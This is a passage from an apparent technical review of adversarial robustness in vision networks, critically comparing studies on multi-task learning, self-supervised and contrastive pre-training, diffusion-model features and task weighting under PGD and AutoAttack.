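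The result also depends on the norm. Mao and colleagues derive it for l2 attacks but run their experiments with l-infinity attacks, where the attacker's gain is ε times the l1 norm of the gradient. Suppose one task depends only on the left half of a picture and another only on the right half. An l2 attacker must divide the budget between the halves, but an l-infinity attacker can change every pixel by the full amount and so attack both tasks at full strength. Under an l-infinity budget, the tasks' gradients cancel only where they have opposite signs for the same colour value.

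### The first experiments

Mao and colleagues first took a trained segmentation network, treated each pixel's label as a task, and attacked random subsets of the pixels. The more labels the attack had to change, the smaller the combined gradient was and the more accurate the network remained. This supports the theorem, but the network's training stayed the same, so the experiment tests only the effect of attacking more outputs.

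They then trained networks on different numbers of tasks, using street scenes from Cityscapes and indoor scenes from Taskonomy, which has labels for many tasks. The combined gradient mostly became shorter as they added tasks. Depth estimation was the exception, and they attributed this to the large range of its outputs, since a larger range leads to larger losses and longer gradients. In a multi-task attack on Cityscapes, adding depth estimation and image reconstruction raised the segmentation score by only 0.6 points, from 15.75 to 16.36.

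The single-task attacks are more relevant to protecting a target task. The next table gives mIoU for segmentation on Cityscapes, where the attacker could change each colour value by 4/255. Houdini is an attack aimed directly at the mIoU score.

| Training | Tasks | Clean | 100-step PGD | 100-step Houdini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | segmentation | 48.58 | 10.15 | 5.04 |
| Ordinary | with depth | 48.61 | 10.51 | 5.14 |
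| Ordinary | with reconstruction | 49.61 | 11.22 | 6.24 |
| Ordinary | with both | 48.19 | 11.52 | 6.21 |
| Adversarial | segmentation | 41.95 | 19.63 | 17.05 |
| Adversarial | with depth | 43.27 | 21.96 | 19.45 |
| Adversarial | with reconstruction | 43.65 | 20.31 | 17.36 |
| Adversarial | with both | 43.26 | 21.83 | 19.16 |

Without adversarial training, the auxiliary tasks added at most 1.4 points under PGD, and the score under attack was still less than a quarter of the clean score. Adversarial training on segmentation alone added about 9.5 points. Auxiliary tasks are therefore no substitute for adversarial training, but they might help when combined with it, since adding depth estimation to adversarial training raised the PGD score by another 2.3 points and also improved the clean score.

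The auxiliary task may not account for all of that gain. According to the supplement to *Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness*, the single-task network trained on one set of attacked pictures per batch, while the multi-task network trained on two, one from an attack on segmentation and one from an attack on all the tasks. Both networks trained for 200 passes, so the multi-task network had twice as many weight updates. In a fair comparison, the single-task network would also have trained on two sets of attacked pictures per batch.

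### The 110 pairs

The broadest test used 11 Taskonomy tasks. Mao and colleagues trained a network for each task alone and another for each of the 110 combinations of a main task and an auxiliary task. They attacked only the main task, using 50 steps of PGD and perturbations of up to 4/255. They report that 90 of the 110 two-task networks were more robust than the network trained on the main task alone, although their results table shows 88. The average improvement was 10.23% relative to the single-task network's score or error under attack. Performance without an attack improved for 70 pairs.

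The effect of adding an auxiliary task varied widely with the main task. All ten auxiliary tasks improved segmentation under attack, and depth estimation raised its mIoU from 13.36 to 19.32. Adding segmentation reduced the error of depth estimation under attack by 59%. But when image reconstruction was the main task, only three of the ten auxiliary tasks helped, and the average effect was slightly negative.

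The count of 90 overstates the evidence. For each pair, the researchers trained one network with an auxiliary weight of 0.1 and one with 0.01, and kept whichever was more robust. If the auxiliary task had no effect and results varied only by chance, the better of two networks would beat a single baseline two thirds of the time, or in about 73 of the 110 pairs. The pairs are also not independent, because all ten pairs with the same main task share one baseline network. If that network was unusually weak, all ten would look like improvements. Some gains, including those between segmentation and depth, are too large for these problems to explain, but many of the others are only a few percent.

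One of the largest gains also looks suspicious. Training a depth-estimation network to estimate surface curvature as well reduced its depth error under attack by 56%, but raised its depth error on clean images by 64%. The attack quadrupled the error of the network trained on depth alone, but raised the error of the network trained on both tasks by only 7%. The added task may have left the network with a cruder estimate of depth that depended less on the image, or the network's gradients may have kept PGD from finding a stronger attack.

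### A larger study

Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness in Multi-Task Learning*, tested the claim on 935 models covering combinations of the same 11 Taskonomy tasks. Their standard attack was PGD with 25 steps and an l-infinity budget of 8/255. They left out Cityscapes because, according to the preprint, earlier work had found such data sets less varied and weak even against single-task attacks.

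Their measure, relative task vulnerability, is the increase in error under attack divided by the clean error. A value of 5 means the attack made the error six times as large, and a lower value means a more robust network. Because the measure is a ratio, it can be compared between tasks with different units.

They varied the conditions of the attack and the size of the network:

- **Norm.** Additional tasks reduced vulnerability to l2 attacks, but not reliably to l-infinity attacks.
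- **Budget.** Among l-infinity budgets of 4/255, 8/255, 16/255 and 32/255, the benefit was unreliable at every budget above 4/255.
- **Encoder.** No type of encoder benefited reliably. With the larger ResNet-50 and ResNet-152, 80% of the multi-task models were more vulnerable to a single-task attack than the matching single-task models.

The l2 result is weaker support than it seems, because Ghamizi and colleagues used a budget of 8/255 (about 0.031) in both norms. In a colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels, the l-infinity budget allows a change with an l2 length of almost 14, about 443 times the l2 budget. The results could therefore differ because of the size of the attack rather than the norm. The theorem also relies on an approximation for small changes, so it should work best for tiny attacks.

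Ghamizi and colleagues give detailed scores for the 20 pairs of main and auxiliary tasks that can be formed from segmentation, two kinds of depth estimation, surface normals (the direction each surface faces) and edge detection. In 11 of these pairs, the equally weighted multi-task model was less vulnerable to a single-task PGD attack than the single-task model. Edge detection and surface normals benefited from every auxiliary task, and segmentation from none. These results contradict the paper's statement that no single-task model was more vulnerable than the multi-task models with the same main task.

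When PGD attacked both tasks at once, the main task was less vulnerable in 16 of the 20 pairs, consistent with the theorem. The four exceptions all had segmentation as the main task. Adding segmentation to depth estimation lowered the vulnerability of depth from 5.61 to 1.99, probably because most of the attack went toward disrupting segmentation. An attacker interested only in depth would target depth alone, and that attack gave a vulnerability of 5.74.

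### Marginal vulnerability

Ghamizi and colleagues proposed that the particular tasks matter more than their number. They define the marginal vulnerability of a task as the change in the vulnerability of the combined loss when the attacker adds that task to the N already under attack. For small changes and equal weights, they prove that

$$\text{marginal vulnerability} \;\le\; \varepsilon\Big(\mathbb{E}\|r_{N+1}\| + \max_{i\le N}\mathbb{E}\|r_i\|\Big)$$

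The first term is the average gradient length of the new task, and the second is that of the most vulnerable existing task. The number of tasks does not appear, so adding tasks does not automatically protect the network if one of them has a very long gradient.

This is only an upper limit, and usually a loose one. In the earlier example with gradients of lengths 1 and 3, the bound allows vulnerability to rise by up to 4ε, but the actual rise is 0.58ε. If both lengths are 1, the bound allows a rise of up to 2ε, but vulnerability falls by 0.29ε. Because the right-hand side is never negative, we can use the bound to flag tasks that might do harm, but not to find tasks that will help.

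To test the idea, they trained a model on five tasks and then attacked one task, two tasks and so on up to all five. In the four sequences they show, vulnerability often rose as more tasks were attacked, most sharply when segmentation was added. Segmentation was also the only task trained with cross-entropy, while the others used the average absolute error. Multiplying a loss by ten makes its gradient ten times as long, so part of what looks like segmentation's inherent vulnerability may come from the scale of its loss.

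Like the theorem from Mao and colleagues, the bound applies to an already trained network as more tasks are attacked. Neither predicts what happens to the target task when training on an additional task changes the encoder.

### Tuned weights and stronger attacks

If one task dominates the combined loss, an obvious remedy is to give it a smaller weight. Ghamizi and colleagues retrained the 20 pairs with weights that the makers of Taskonomy had chosen to improve clean performance. Every pair became less vulnerable to PGD than with equal weights, often by a wide margin. For depth estimation with segmentation as the auxiliary task, vulnerability fell from 5.74 to 1.25.

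They suspected gradient masking and tried two stronger attacks. The first, Auto-PGD, is the part of AutoAttack that adjusts its own step size. The second, their own WGD, reweights each task's gradient at every step according to how much that task's loss has changed since the attack began. For the same pair, Auto-PGD gave a vulnerability of 17.17 with equal weights and 18.27 with tuned ones, while WGD gave 12.86 and 12.66, respectively.

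The counts below come from their published scores for the 20 pairs.

| Attack | Equal weights less vulnerable than one task | Tuned weights less vulnerable than one task | Tuned weights less vulnerable than equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 11 | 20 | 20 |
| Auto-PGD | 9 | 8 | 11 |
| WGD | 11 | 11 | 6 |

Under the stronger attacks, adding an auxiliary task helped in about half of the pairs, whether or not the weights were tuned, although the PGD results alone would suggest that a well-weighted task always helps. Some of the differences are also small compared with the noise. The vulnerability of edge detection alone to Auto-PGD was 81.77 in the equal-weight results and 68.06 in the tuned ones, even though a single-task model has no weights to tune.

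Ghamizi and colleagues concluded that the only remaining way to improve robustness is to add less vulnerable tasks, and that every main task had at least one auxiliary task that helped. The second claim is not true of edge detection under Auto-PGD, where all four auxiliary tasks made the model more vulnerable. The results for surface normals support their conclusions best. With equal weights, all four auxiliary tasks reduced the vulnerability of surface normals under all three attacks, and segmentation reduced it most, from 19.02 to 12.99 under Auto-PGD. But they had identified segmentation as the main source of vulnerability, so a task that is easy to attack can still be a useful auxiliary task.

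None of these models had adversarial training. Later methods use task weights differently, adjusting them automatically during adversarial training, when the network also learns from attacked pictures.

### Why the two studies disagree

Both studies used Taskonomy and a ResNet-18 encoder, but their main tests differed in other ways:

| | Mao and colleagues, 110 pairs | Ghamizi and colleagues, equal-weight models |
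|---|---|---|
| Auxiliary weight relative to the main task | 0.1 or 0.01, whichever was more robust | 1 |
| PGD attack | 50 steps, budget 4/255 | 25 steps, budget 8/255 |
| Measure | Score or error under attack | Increase in error, relative to clean error |

An auxiliary task with a weight of 0.01 has only a small effect on the encoder, while one with a weight of 1 can dominate much of the training. This difference may matter for segmentation, which became more robust to PGD with each of ten auxiliary tasks at the small weights used by Mao and colleagues, but with none of the four tested at equal weights. With tuned weights, segmentation again became more robust to PGD with each of the four, but under Auto-PGD only one of those four pairs was less vulnerable than segmentation alone, by 0.01.

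Mao and colleagues did not run Auto-PGD, so a stronger attack might remove part of their gains on Taskonomy. They found that running PGD for more steps made little difference, so the attack did not stop too soon, but misleading gradients could still have weakened it. Their Cityscapes results are more convincing on this point because the segmentation gains also appeared under Houdini and an attack with momentum.

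The choice of measure also changes how large an effect appears. Depth estimation raised the segmentation mIoU under attack from 13.36 to 19.32, a relative gain of 45%. Relative vulnerability, the percentage by which an attack increases the error, barely improved. With error defined as 100 minus the mIoU, the attack raised it by 53% for segmentation alone (from 56.8 to 86.6) and by 50% with depth estimation (from 53.7 to 80.7). The score under attack is more useful to someone who needs correct answers under attack, since relative vulnerability can improve just because the clean error got worse.

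The attack budgets may also explain some of the disagreement. The first study tested its pairs at a budget of 4/255, and the second found the benefit unreliable only above that budget. The evidence therefore fits a small benefit against weak attacks when the auxiliary task has a low weight, but not the general claim that more tasks make a network more robust.

### Later tests

In an independent study of street scenes, *Improved Noise and Attack Robustness for Semantic Segmentation*, Klingner (2020) trained a segmentation network on Cityscapes together with depth estimation that needs no depth labels. The network was consistently more robust than the single-task baseline to both random noise and adversarial attacks. The depth task was needed only during training.

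*Attacking All Tasks at Once Using Adversarial Examples in Multi-Task Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) studied how much of a network its tasks should share. It compared networks that split into separate branches earlier or later, using Taskonomy and NYUv2, a data set with three tasks. Networks that shared more parameters were more vulnerable. When two tasks rely on the same features, a change designed to spoil one is more likely to spoil the other. However, sharing saves computation and can improve clean accuracy.

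They also found that the usual multi-task attack is weak. On NYUv2, an attack on the sum of the losses had nearly the same effect as an attack on segmentation alone, because segmentation had the largest gradients. Their alternative divides each task's gradient by its current loss before adding them up, and moves each colour value in the direction

$$\mathrm{sign}\Big(\sum_i \frac{\nabla_x L_i}{L_i}\Big)$$

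so that a task with a large loss no longer dominates. This attack was up to 80.41% more effective than the earlier ones on ordinarily trained networks, and up to 18.65% more effective on adversarially trained ones. Some of the apparent difficulty of attacking many tasks at once therefore came from a poorly balanced attack. Zhang, Liu and colleagues write that the 2022 study overturned the conclusion of Mao and colleagues, but that goes further than Ghamizi and colleagues themselves, who say that they only tone down its generality.

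A second task might still be useful as a check on the first. Mao and colleagues suggest that if an attack disrupts a car's object recognition, the car could still rely on its depth estimates to avoid an accident. *Stealthy Multi-Task Adversarial Attacks* (2024) proposes attacks that degrade chosen tasks while preserving performance on the rest. Under such an attack, the depth estimates might stay accurate, but they would look normal, so the car couldn't use them to detect that object recognition had failed.

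### Choosing a task without testing them all

If some auxiliary tasks help and others do harm, someone has to find out which, and training and attacking a network for every combination is expensive even before counting the cost of labels. Ghamizi and colleagues tested three cheaper predictors of a combination's vulnerability:

| Predictor | What it predicts | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability with a smaller encoder, ResNet-18 | Vulnerability with ResNet-50 | 0.94 |
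| Clean performance on the main task | Vulnerability | 0.98 |
| Vulnerability after 50 training passes | Vulnerability after 150 passes | 0.55 |

They recommend the first two. Early stopping saves two thirds of the training but gives a much less reliable ranking.

The high correlations may be of little help in choosing an auxiliary task. Each seems to combine results for five main tasks, which differ widely in vulnerability. With equal weights under PGD, segmentation always scored below 1 and edge detection always above 12. A predictor that ignored the auxiliary task and gave every combination the average for its main task would have a correlation of 0.96 with those scores. A useful predictor has to rank the auxiliary tasks for one main task, and a correlation across all five main tasks doesn't test this. Clean performance and relative vulnerability are also mathematically linked, because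 relative vulnerability is calculated by dividing by the clean error.

Clean performance can be a poor guide to choosing an auxiliary task for robustness. The supplement to *Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness* reports scores for ten auxiliary tasks for depth estimation. Reshading (predicting how the scene would look under a particular light) gave the lowest clean error but the highest error under attack, 8% worse than training on depth alone.

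## Self-supervised tasks and learned features as training signals

Most of the auxiliary tasks in the Taskonomy experiments need a separate label for every picture, but a self-supervised task gets its labels from the picture itself. For example, a program rotates the picture and the network learns to predict the angle. Researchers either add the self-supervised task's loss to the loss of the target task (joint training), or train the encoder on the self-supervised task first and then start adversarial training on the target task from those weights (pre-training). A newer method trains the classifier to reproduce the internal features of a diffusion model. All of these signals have raised robust accuracy, but most of the gains shrink when the baseline is stronger.

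### Rotation as a joint task

Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2019), in *Using Self-Supervised Learning Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, added rotation prediction to adversarial training on CIFAR-10. Their network has a second head that uses the same features as the classification head and chooses between 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. Stripes may be enough to recognize a zebra, but not to tell whether it is upside down, so the task should lead the encoder to learn shapes as well as textures. The loss is

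$$L = L_{\text{CE}}\big(y,\,p(y\mid x')\big) + \frac{\lambda}{4}\sum_{r} L_{\text{CE}}\big(r,\,p_{\text{rot}}(r\mid R_r(x'))\big)$$

where L_CE is cross-entropy, x′ is the attacked picture, R_r rotates it by the angle r, and λ is 0.5. A training step goes as follows:

1. Run ten steps of PGD on the picture to raise the sum of the classification and rotation losses.
2. Rotate the attacked picture to all four angles and calculate the average rotation loss.
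3. Change the weights to lower the classification loss plus half the rotation loss.

Attacking only the classification loss in the first step worked about equally well, so the benefit comes from the added task, not the changed attack. At test time, the attacker targets only classification.

At a budget of 8/255, robust accuracy rose from 44.8% to 50.4%, and clean accuracy fell from 84.2% to 83.5%. Robust accuracy was the same against 20-step and 100-step PGD. A gradient-free attack did no better, which makes gradient masking less likely.

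Rotation prediction helped much less with a better loss, raising the robust accuracy of TRADES by only 1.22 points. The differences Hendrycks and colleagues report imply about 51.4% for TRADES alone, so changing the loss helped more than adding the task. They also don't mention early stopping when describing the training, so some of the 5.6-point gain may come from a reduction in robust overfitting.

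### Pre-training on puzzles

*Adversarial Robustness* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2020) compared three self-supervised tasks for pre-training: rotation prediction, Jigsaw and Selfie. In Jigsaw, the network has to work out how the patches of a picture were shuffled, and in Selfie it has to pick the right patch for each gap. Pre-training and fine-tuning (the later training on the target task) both used CIFAR-10, so any gain must come from making better use of the same data, as with generated pictures.

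They pre-trained with and without an attack on the puzzle's loss, and fine-tuned either the whole network or only the layers after the pre-trained ones. The table gives robust accuracy against 20 steps of PGD. Adversarial training without pre-training reached 47.22%.

| Pre-training | Fine-tuning | Selfie | Rotation | Jigsaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Adversarial, whole network | 50.42% | 50.95% | 50.94% |
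| Adversarial | Adversarial, whole network | 51.05% | 50.40% | 49.61% |
| Adversarial | Adversarial, pre-trained layers frozen | 37.65% | 45.10% | 32.59% |
| Adversarial | Ordinary, pre-trained layers frozen | 6.30% | 18.22% | 2.68% |
| Adversarial | Ordinary, whole network | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

Ordinary fine-tuning of the whole network removed all the robustness from adversarial pre-training. With full adversarial fine-tuning, pre-training still added 2.4 to 3.8 points, but little of that gain came from the attacks used during pre-training. Those attacks improved results with Selfie by 0.6 points and slightly worsened results with the other two tasks.

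The comparison probably favours pre-training. Chen, Liu and colleagues kept the weights with the best clean accuracy, which came after 99 training passes for the baseline and 45 to 60 for the pre-trained networks. By pass 99, the baseline had probably lost some accuracy to robust overfitting. Some of the same researchers later tested Selfie with TRADES on a smaller network, chose the weights by robust accuracy, and found a gain of only 0.5 points.

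Increasing the number of pre-training images from Tiny Images from 30,000 to 150,000 raised the final robust accuracy slightly, from 49.64% to 50.61%. This is no better than the best result from pre-training on CIFAR-10 itself.

Joint training and pre-training with rotation gave similar results. The pre-trained network was 0.74 points less accurate under PGD, but 1.97 points more accurate on unaltered pictures and better against all 12 attacks that neither network had trained on. Averaging the predictions of three networks, one pre-trained on each puzzle, gave 54.64% accuracy, but it requires running all three on every picture.

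### Contrastive learning under attack

A contrastive task treats every picture as a class of its own. SimCLR, a common version, makes two copies of each picture in a batch and changes each by random cropping and colour distortion. The network turns each copy into a list of numbers z, and training makes the lists for two copies of the same picture more alike than those for different pictures. The loss for one copy is

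$$\ell = -\log\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z,z^{+})/\tau)}{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z,z^{+})/\tau)+\sum_k \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z,z^{-}_k)/\tau)}$$

z⁺ comes from the other copy of the same picture, and the z⁻ₖ, called negatives, come from copies of other pictures. The cosine similarity sim ranges from −1 to 1, and the temperature τ controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss.

The formula contains no class label, so PGD can attack an unlabeled picture. Suppose τ is 0.5 and a copy has a similarity of 0.9 to its partner and 0.1 to each of three negatives. The loss is 0.47. If an attack lowers the similarity to the partner to 0.3 and raises the similarity to one negative to 0.7, the loss becomes 1.52. Training on the attacked copy teaches the network to match it with its partner again.

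Two groups developed this idea in 2020, with slightly different losses:

- RoCL, from Kim, Tack and Hwang (2020), in *Adversarial Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning*, attacks one copy and trains the network to give similar features to that copy, its attacked version and the second copy.
- ACL, from Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Pre-Training by Adversarial Contrastive Learning*, adds the loss for two unaltered copies to the loss for two attacked ones, with equal weight. ("Unaltered" here means not attacked, since both copies still have the random crops and colours.)

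ACL also needs separate batch normalization for the two pairs. Batch normalization rescales features by their average and spread within a batch, and these differ between attacked and unattacked pictures. When both shared one set of values, robust accuracy after fine-tuning fell from 52.82% to 40.10%. The attack during pre-training mattered in these experiments, unlike in those with puzzles. SimCLR pre-training without attacks gave 49.97%, barely above the 49.36% without any pre-training.

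The contrastive loss also pushes apart pictures of the same class, which is a weakness. Jiang and colleagues used batches of 512, so a picture of a frog had about 50 other frogs among its negatives. The survey *Adversarial Pretraining of Self-Supervised Deep Networks* (2022) describes work that attributes the greater vulnerability of self-supervised models to these false negatives and removes them when training with RoCL or ACL. *Adversarial Contrastive Learning by Permuting Cluster Assignments* (2022) clusters similar pictures and uses the clusters as pseudo-labels to guide the attack.

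### What remains after full adversarial fine-tuning

Contrastive pre-training can produce fairly robust features without class labels. Kim and colleagues pre-trained a ResNet-18 encoder with RoCL, froze it, and used labels only to train a linear classifier on its features. Robust accuracy was 40.27%, or 47.69% when they trained the classifier adversarially. Supervised adversarial training of the whole network gave 44.50%, and TRADES gave 48.01%.

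The table shows how much pre-training adds to full adversarial fine-tuning when every image is labeled. It gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD at a budget of 8/255. Each row compares two networks of the same design, one starting from random weights and one from pre-trained weights.

| Pre-training | Network | Fine-tuning loss | Random start | Pre-trained start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfie, first test | ResNet-50 | Plain adversarial | 47.22% | 51.05% |
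| Selfie, later test | ResNet-18 | TRADES | 49.36% | 49.83% |
| ACL | ResNet-18 | TRADES | 49.36% | 52.82% |
| ACL | WRN-34-10 | TRADES | 55.46% | 56.72% |
| RoCL | ResNet-18 | Plain adversarial | 44.50% | 40.77% |
| RoCL | ResNet-50 | Plain adversarial | 46.76% | 50.60% |
| RoCL | ResNet-18 | TRADES | 48.01% | 43.85% |
| RoCL | ResNet-50 | TRADES | 53.49% | 45.68% |

ACL gave the most consistent gain, but the gain fell from 3.5 points with ResNet-18 to 1.3 with the larger WRN-34-10. On CIFAR-100, which has only 500 training images per class, ACL improved ResNet-18 by 5.3 points.

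Kim and colleagues write that networks fine-tuned from RoCL are more robust than those trained from scratch, but this held in only one of their four comparisons. RoCL did better when they kept its contrastive loss during fine-tuning, which made the loss a joint task as well as a pretraining task. Robust accuracy was then 49.66% with ResNet-18 and 52.44% with ResNet-50, both over 5 points higher than with plain adversarial training. TRADES alone was still about a point better with ResNet-50.

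They also report that RoCL resists l2 attacks better than supervised training does, though neither kind of network had trained on them. However, the l2 attack seems to have been weak. At a budget of 0.5, even an ordinarily trained ResNet-18 classified 13% of the pictures correctly.

Pre-training helped far more when labels were scarce. Jiang and colleagues combined it with the pseudo-labelling method of Uesato and colleagues, and hid most of the CIFAR-10 labels but kept all the images.

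| Share of labels kept | No pre-training | Selfie | ACL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50.43% | 50.37% | 51.09% |
| 1% | 30.46% | 37.75% | 50.67% |

With 1% of the labels (500 in all), ACL raised robust accuracy by 20 points. The model that generated the pseudo-labels also started from the pre-trained weights and labelled 86.73% of the training images correctly, compared with 37.67% without pre-training. This agrees with the finding of Zhang, Han and colleagues that poor pseudo-labels are the main limit when true labels are scarce. With 10% of the labels, pre-training raised robust accuracy by less than a point but improved clean accuracy from 70.79% to 76.66%.

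### Features from a diffusion model

To remove noise from a picture, a diffusion model has to work out what the picture shows. Its internal features are therefore useful for classification, and Huang and colleagues use them as an additional target during adversarial training:

1. Add a small amount of noise to an unattacked training picture, run it through a frozen diffusion model, and average the activations of one middle layer over the picture.
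2. Attack the same picture as usual and compute the classifier's features for the attacked version.
3. Use a small projection head to convert the classifier's features to the format of the diffusion features, and train the classifier to make the two match.

With h for the classifier's features, g for the projection head and f for the diffusion features, the loss is

$$L = L_{\text{AT}} - \lambda\,\mathrm{sim}\big(g(h(x')),\,f(\tilde{x})\big)$$

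where L_AT is the adversarial training loss (TRADES in these experiments), x′ is the attacked picture and x̃ is the unattacked picture with noise added. The similarity is again cosine similarity, and λ is 1.2. Because the target comes from the unattacked picture, the classifier learns to produce the same features whatever the attacker does. After training, the diffusion model and the projection head are no longer needed.

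The table shows accuracy without and with the added signal. The budget is 8/255, or 4/255 for ImageNet.

| Data set | Network | Generated pictures | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | WRN-34-10 | none | 84.62% → 89.18% | 55.27% → 57.71% |
| CIFAR-10 | WRN-28-10 | 1 million | 91.12% → 92.32% | 63.35% → 64.09% |
| CIFAR-10 | WRN-28-10 | 20 million | 92.44% → 93.17% | 67.31% → 67.86% |
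| CIFAR-10 | Vision transformer | 50 million | 94.35% → 95.13% | 71.31% → 72.03% |
| CIFAR-100 | WRN-28-10 | 1 million | 68.34% → 69.85% | 35.72% → 36.27% |
| CIFAR-100 | Vision transformer | 1 million | 68.53% → 69.95% | 36.52% → 37.43% |
| ImageNet | ConvNeXt-B | none | 71.91% → 74.53% | 49.40% → 51.77% |
| ImageNet | ConvNeXt-B | 4 million | 74.40% → 76.30% | 54.34% → 56.42% |
| ImageNet | Vision transformer | none | 73.75% → 76.23% | 51.62% → 52.95% |
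| ImageNet | Vision transformer | 4 million | 74.67% → 76.86% | 54.88% → 55.53% |

Both scores improved in every row, generally by several times the spread between repeated runs. On CIFAR-10, the gains are small once generated pictures are added. With a million generated pictures, 400 training passes with the features gave about the same robust accuracy as 800 without them (64.09% compared with 63.96%). The ImageNet networks started from DINOv3's pre-trained weights. A vision transformer trained on ImageNet from scratch gained more from the features, going from 48.06% to 50.24%.

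The same diffusion model can provide both the features and the generated images, so the two might have the same effect. To look for a difference, Huang and colleagues took CIFAR-10 networks trained with the diffusion features and again counted the directions needed for clean accuracy. They also counted how many directions gave the highest robust accuracy.

| Training | Directions for clean accuracy | Directions for robust accuracy |
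|---|---|---|
| Neither | 14 | 9 |
| Generated pictures | 11 | 11 |
| Diffusion features | 42 | 22 |
| Both | 15 | 23 |

The features made the network spread its information over more directions, while the generated images concentrated the information it needed for clean accuracy in fewer directions. This suggests that the two work differently, but it doesn't explain the gains in robustness, because generated images improve robustness much more than the features do while changing the number of directions only slightly. The accuracy scores also suggest some overlap between the two. On ImageNet, adding generated images halved the gain from the features for the vision transformer but hardly changed it for ConvNeXt-B.

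Other feature targets did worse. Huang and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier on noisy images, using the same architecture as the diffusion model's encoder, and used its features as the target. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 62.62%, compared with 63.35% without any target. On ImageNet they tried features from three pre-trained models, DINOv3, MAE and CLIP, and training collapsed within a few epochs even when they reduced λ to 0.1. DINOv3 was unusable as a target even though its weights were a good starting point for training. The diffusion model's training data may matter too. Stable Diffusion 1.5, a general-purpose image generator, added about 0.25 points on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.74 for a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10.

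### Diffusion features without adversarial training

Diffusion features can give a classifier some robustness without adversarial training. In *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers*, Yagoda, Abu-Hussein and Giryes (2025) froze a diffusion model and trained only a small classification head on its features, using clean images. On CIFAR-10, their best head had 73% clean accuracy and 56% accuracy under AutoAttack. They say the method still performs below the best adversarially trained networks and present it as a low-compute alternative.

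Even 56% is probably far too high. The method adds fresh random noise to every input, so the gradient changes between runs and can mislead an attack. A proper test averages the gradient over many draws of the noise. When Huang and colleagues did this for another head, its accuracy fell from the reported 46.0% to 17.3%.

The best head's published AutoAttack score was already suspect. It was higher than the head's 44.38% accuracy against Auto-PGD, which should not happen because AutoAttack includes Auto-PGD. When Huang and colleagues fixed the noise to remove the randomness, the diffusion features were more robust to small changes than an ordinary classifier's features, but they still needed adversarial training to be competitive.

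### Comparing the signals

The gains in the table are in percentage points of robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, after adversarial training of the whole network.

| Signal | Gain | Effect of more data or labels | Main attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation as a joint task | 5.6, or 1.2 with TRADES | not tested | PGD, up to 100 steps |
| Selfie pre-training | 3.8, or 0.5 in a later test | 1 point more with five times the pre-training pictures | PGD, 20 steps |
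| ACL pre-training | 3.5, or 1.3 with a larger network | gain falls from 20 to under 1 as labels rise from 1% to 10% | PGD |
| Diffusion features | 2.4 without generated pictures | gain falls to between 0.5 and 1.3 with generated pictures | AutoAttack |

Diffusion features have the smallest reported gain but the strongest evidence, because only they were tested with AutoAttack and in combination with a leading training method. The other gains could shrink under a stronger attack, as some of BiaMAT's did. Pre-training with ACL is most useful when there are many images but only a few hundred labels. For a fully labelled data set, generated images improve robustness more than any of these signals, and diffusion features can add a little more.

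## How tasks are weighted during adversarial training

Adversarial training with one auxiliary task can involve four losses, because the target and auxiliary tasks each have one loss on clean images and another on attacked images. All four affect the shared encoder, so each needs a weight. In the Taskonomy experiments, weights chosen in advance did not reliably protect against stronger attacks. Guided adversarial training (GAT), which Ghamizi and colleagues proposed in 2023, recalculates the weights for every batch. Its reported gains are large, but many shrink or disappear under stronger attacks, and most of the methods it outperformed scored far below their published results.

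### Why a fixed weighted sum can fail

The usual approach is to minimize a weighted sum of the task losses, with fixed weights. Sener and Koltun (2018), in *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization*, argue that this makes sense only if the tasks don't compete. If they do, the weights determine which task suffers, and there is usually no agreed rate for trading one task's loss against another's. Finding good weights by trial and error also takes many training runs.

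With equal task weights, one loss can fall much faster than another just because its gradient is longer. For example, suppose the encoder has only two parameters (the network's weights, as distinct from the task weights), and the gradients of two losses are g₁ = (1, 0) and g₂ = (0, 2). With equal task weights, a training step moves the parameters against the average gradient, (0.5, 1). For a small step, each loss falls in proportion to the dot product of its gradient with this average, which is 0.5 for the first loss and 2 for the second, so the second falls four times as fast.

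Two tasks' gradients conflict when their dot product is negative, as it is for (1, 0) and (−2, 1). The average of these two gradients is (−0.5, 0.5), so a gradient descent step using this average lowers the second loss but raises the first.

When task gradients conflict, a small enough step still lowers the sum of the losses. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020) argue in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* that conflict becomes harmful when one gradient is also much larger than the other and the loss has high curvature. A step of normal size then lowers the dominant task's loss by less than the gradients predict and raises the other task's loss by more.

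Clean and adversarial losses can conflict even without an auxiliary task. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Conflict-Aware Adversarial Training*, measured this with a linear classifier that tells handwritten ones from twos, a problem simple enough for the worst-case attack to have an exact formula. Their measure is

$$\mu = \|g_c\|\,\|g_a\|\,(1-\cos\phi)$$

where g_c and g_a are the gradients of the clean and adversarial losses and φ is the angle between them. The measure grew roughly with the square of the attack budget, in line with an upper limit that they proved. Both clean and robust accuracy fell as it grew, but this doesn't show that conflict was the cause, because a larger budget makes the problem harder anyway.

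### The shortest combined gradient

The multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), which Jean-Antoine Désidéri published in 2012, chooses new task weights at every step. For T losses with gradients g₁, …, g_T, it solves

$$\min_{\alpha}\; \Big\|\sum_{i=1}^{T}\alpha_i\, g_i\Big\|_2^2 \quad\text{with}\quad \alpha_i \ge 0,\;\; \sum_{i=1}^{T}\alpha_i = 1$$

The weighted averages of the gradients form a region called their convex hull. For two gradients, it is the line segment between their tips. MGDA finds the shortest vector in this region and moves the parameters in the opposite direction.

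With two gradients, the first one's weight has a simple formula, and any result outside the range from 0 to 1 is moved to the nearer end:

$$\alpha_1 = \frac{(g_2-g_1)\cdot g_2}{\|g_1-g_2\|_2^2}$$

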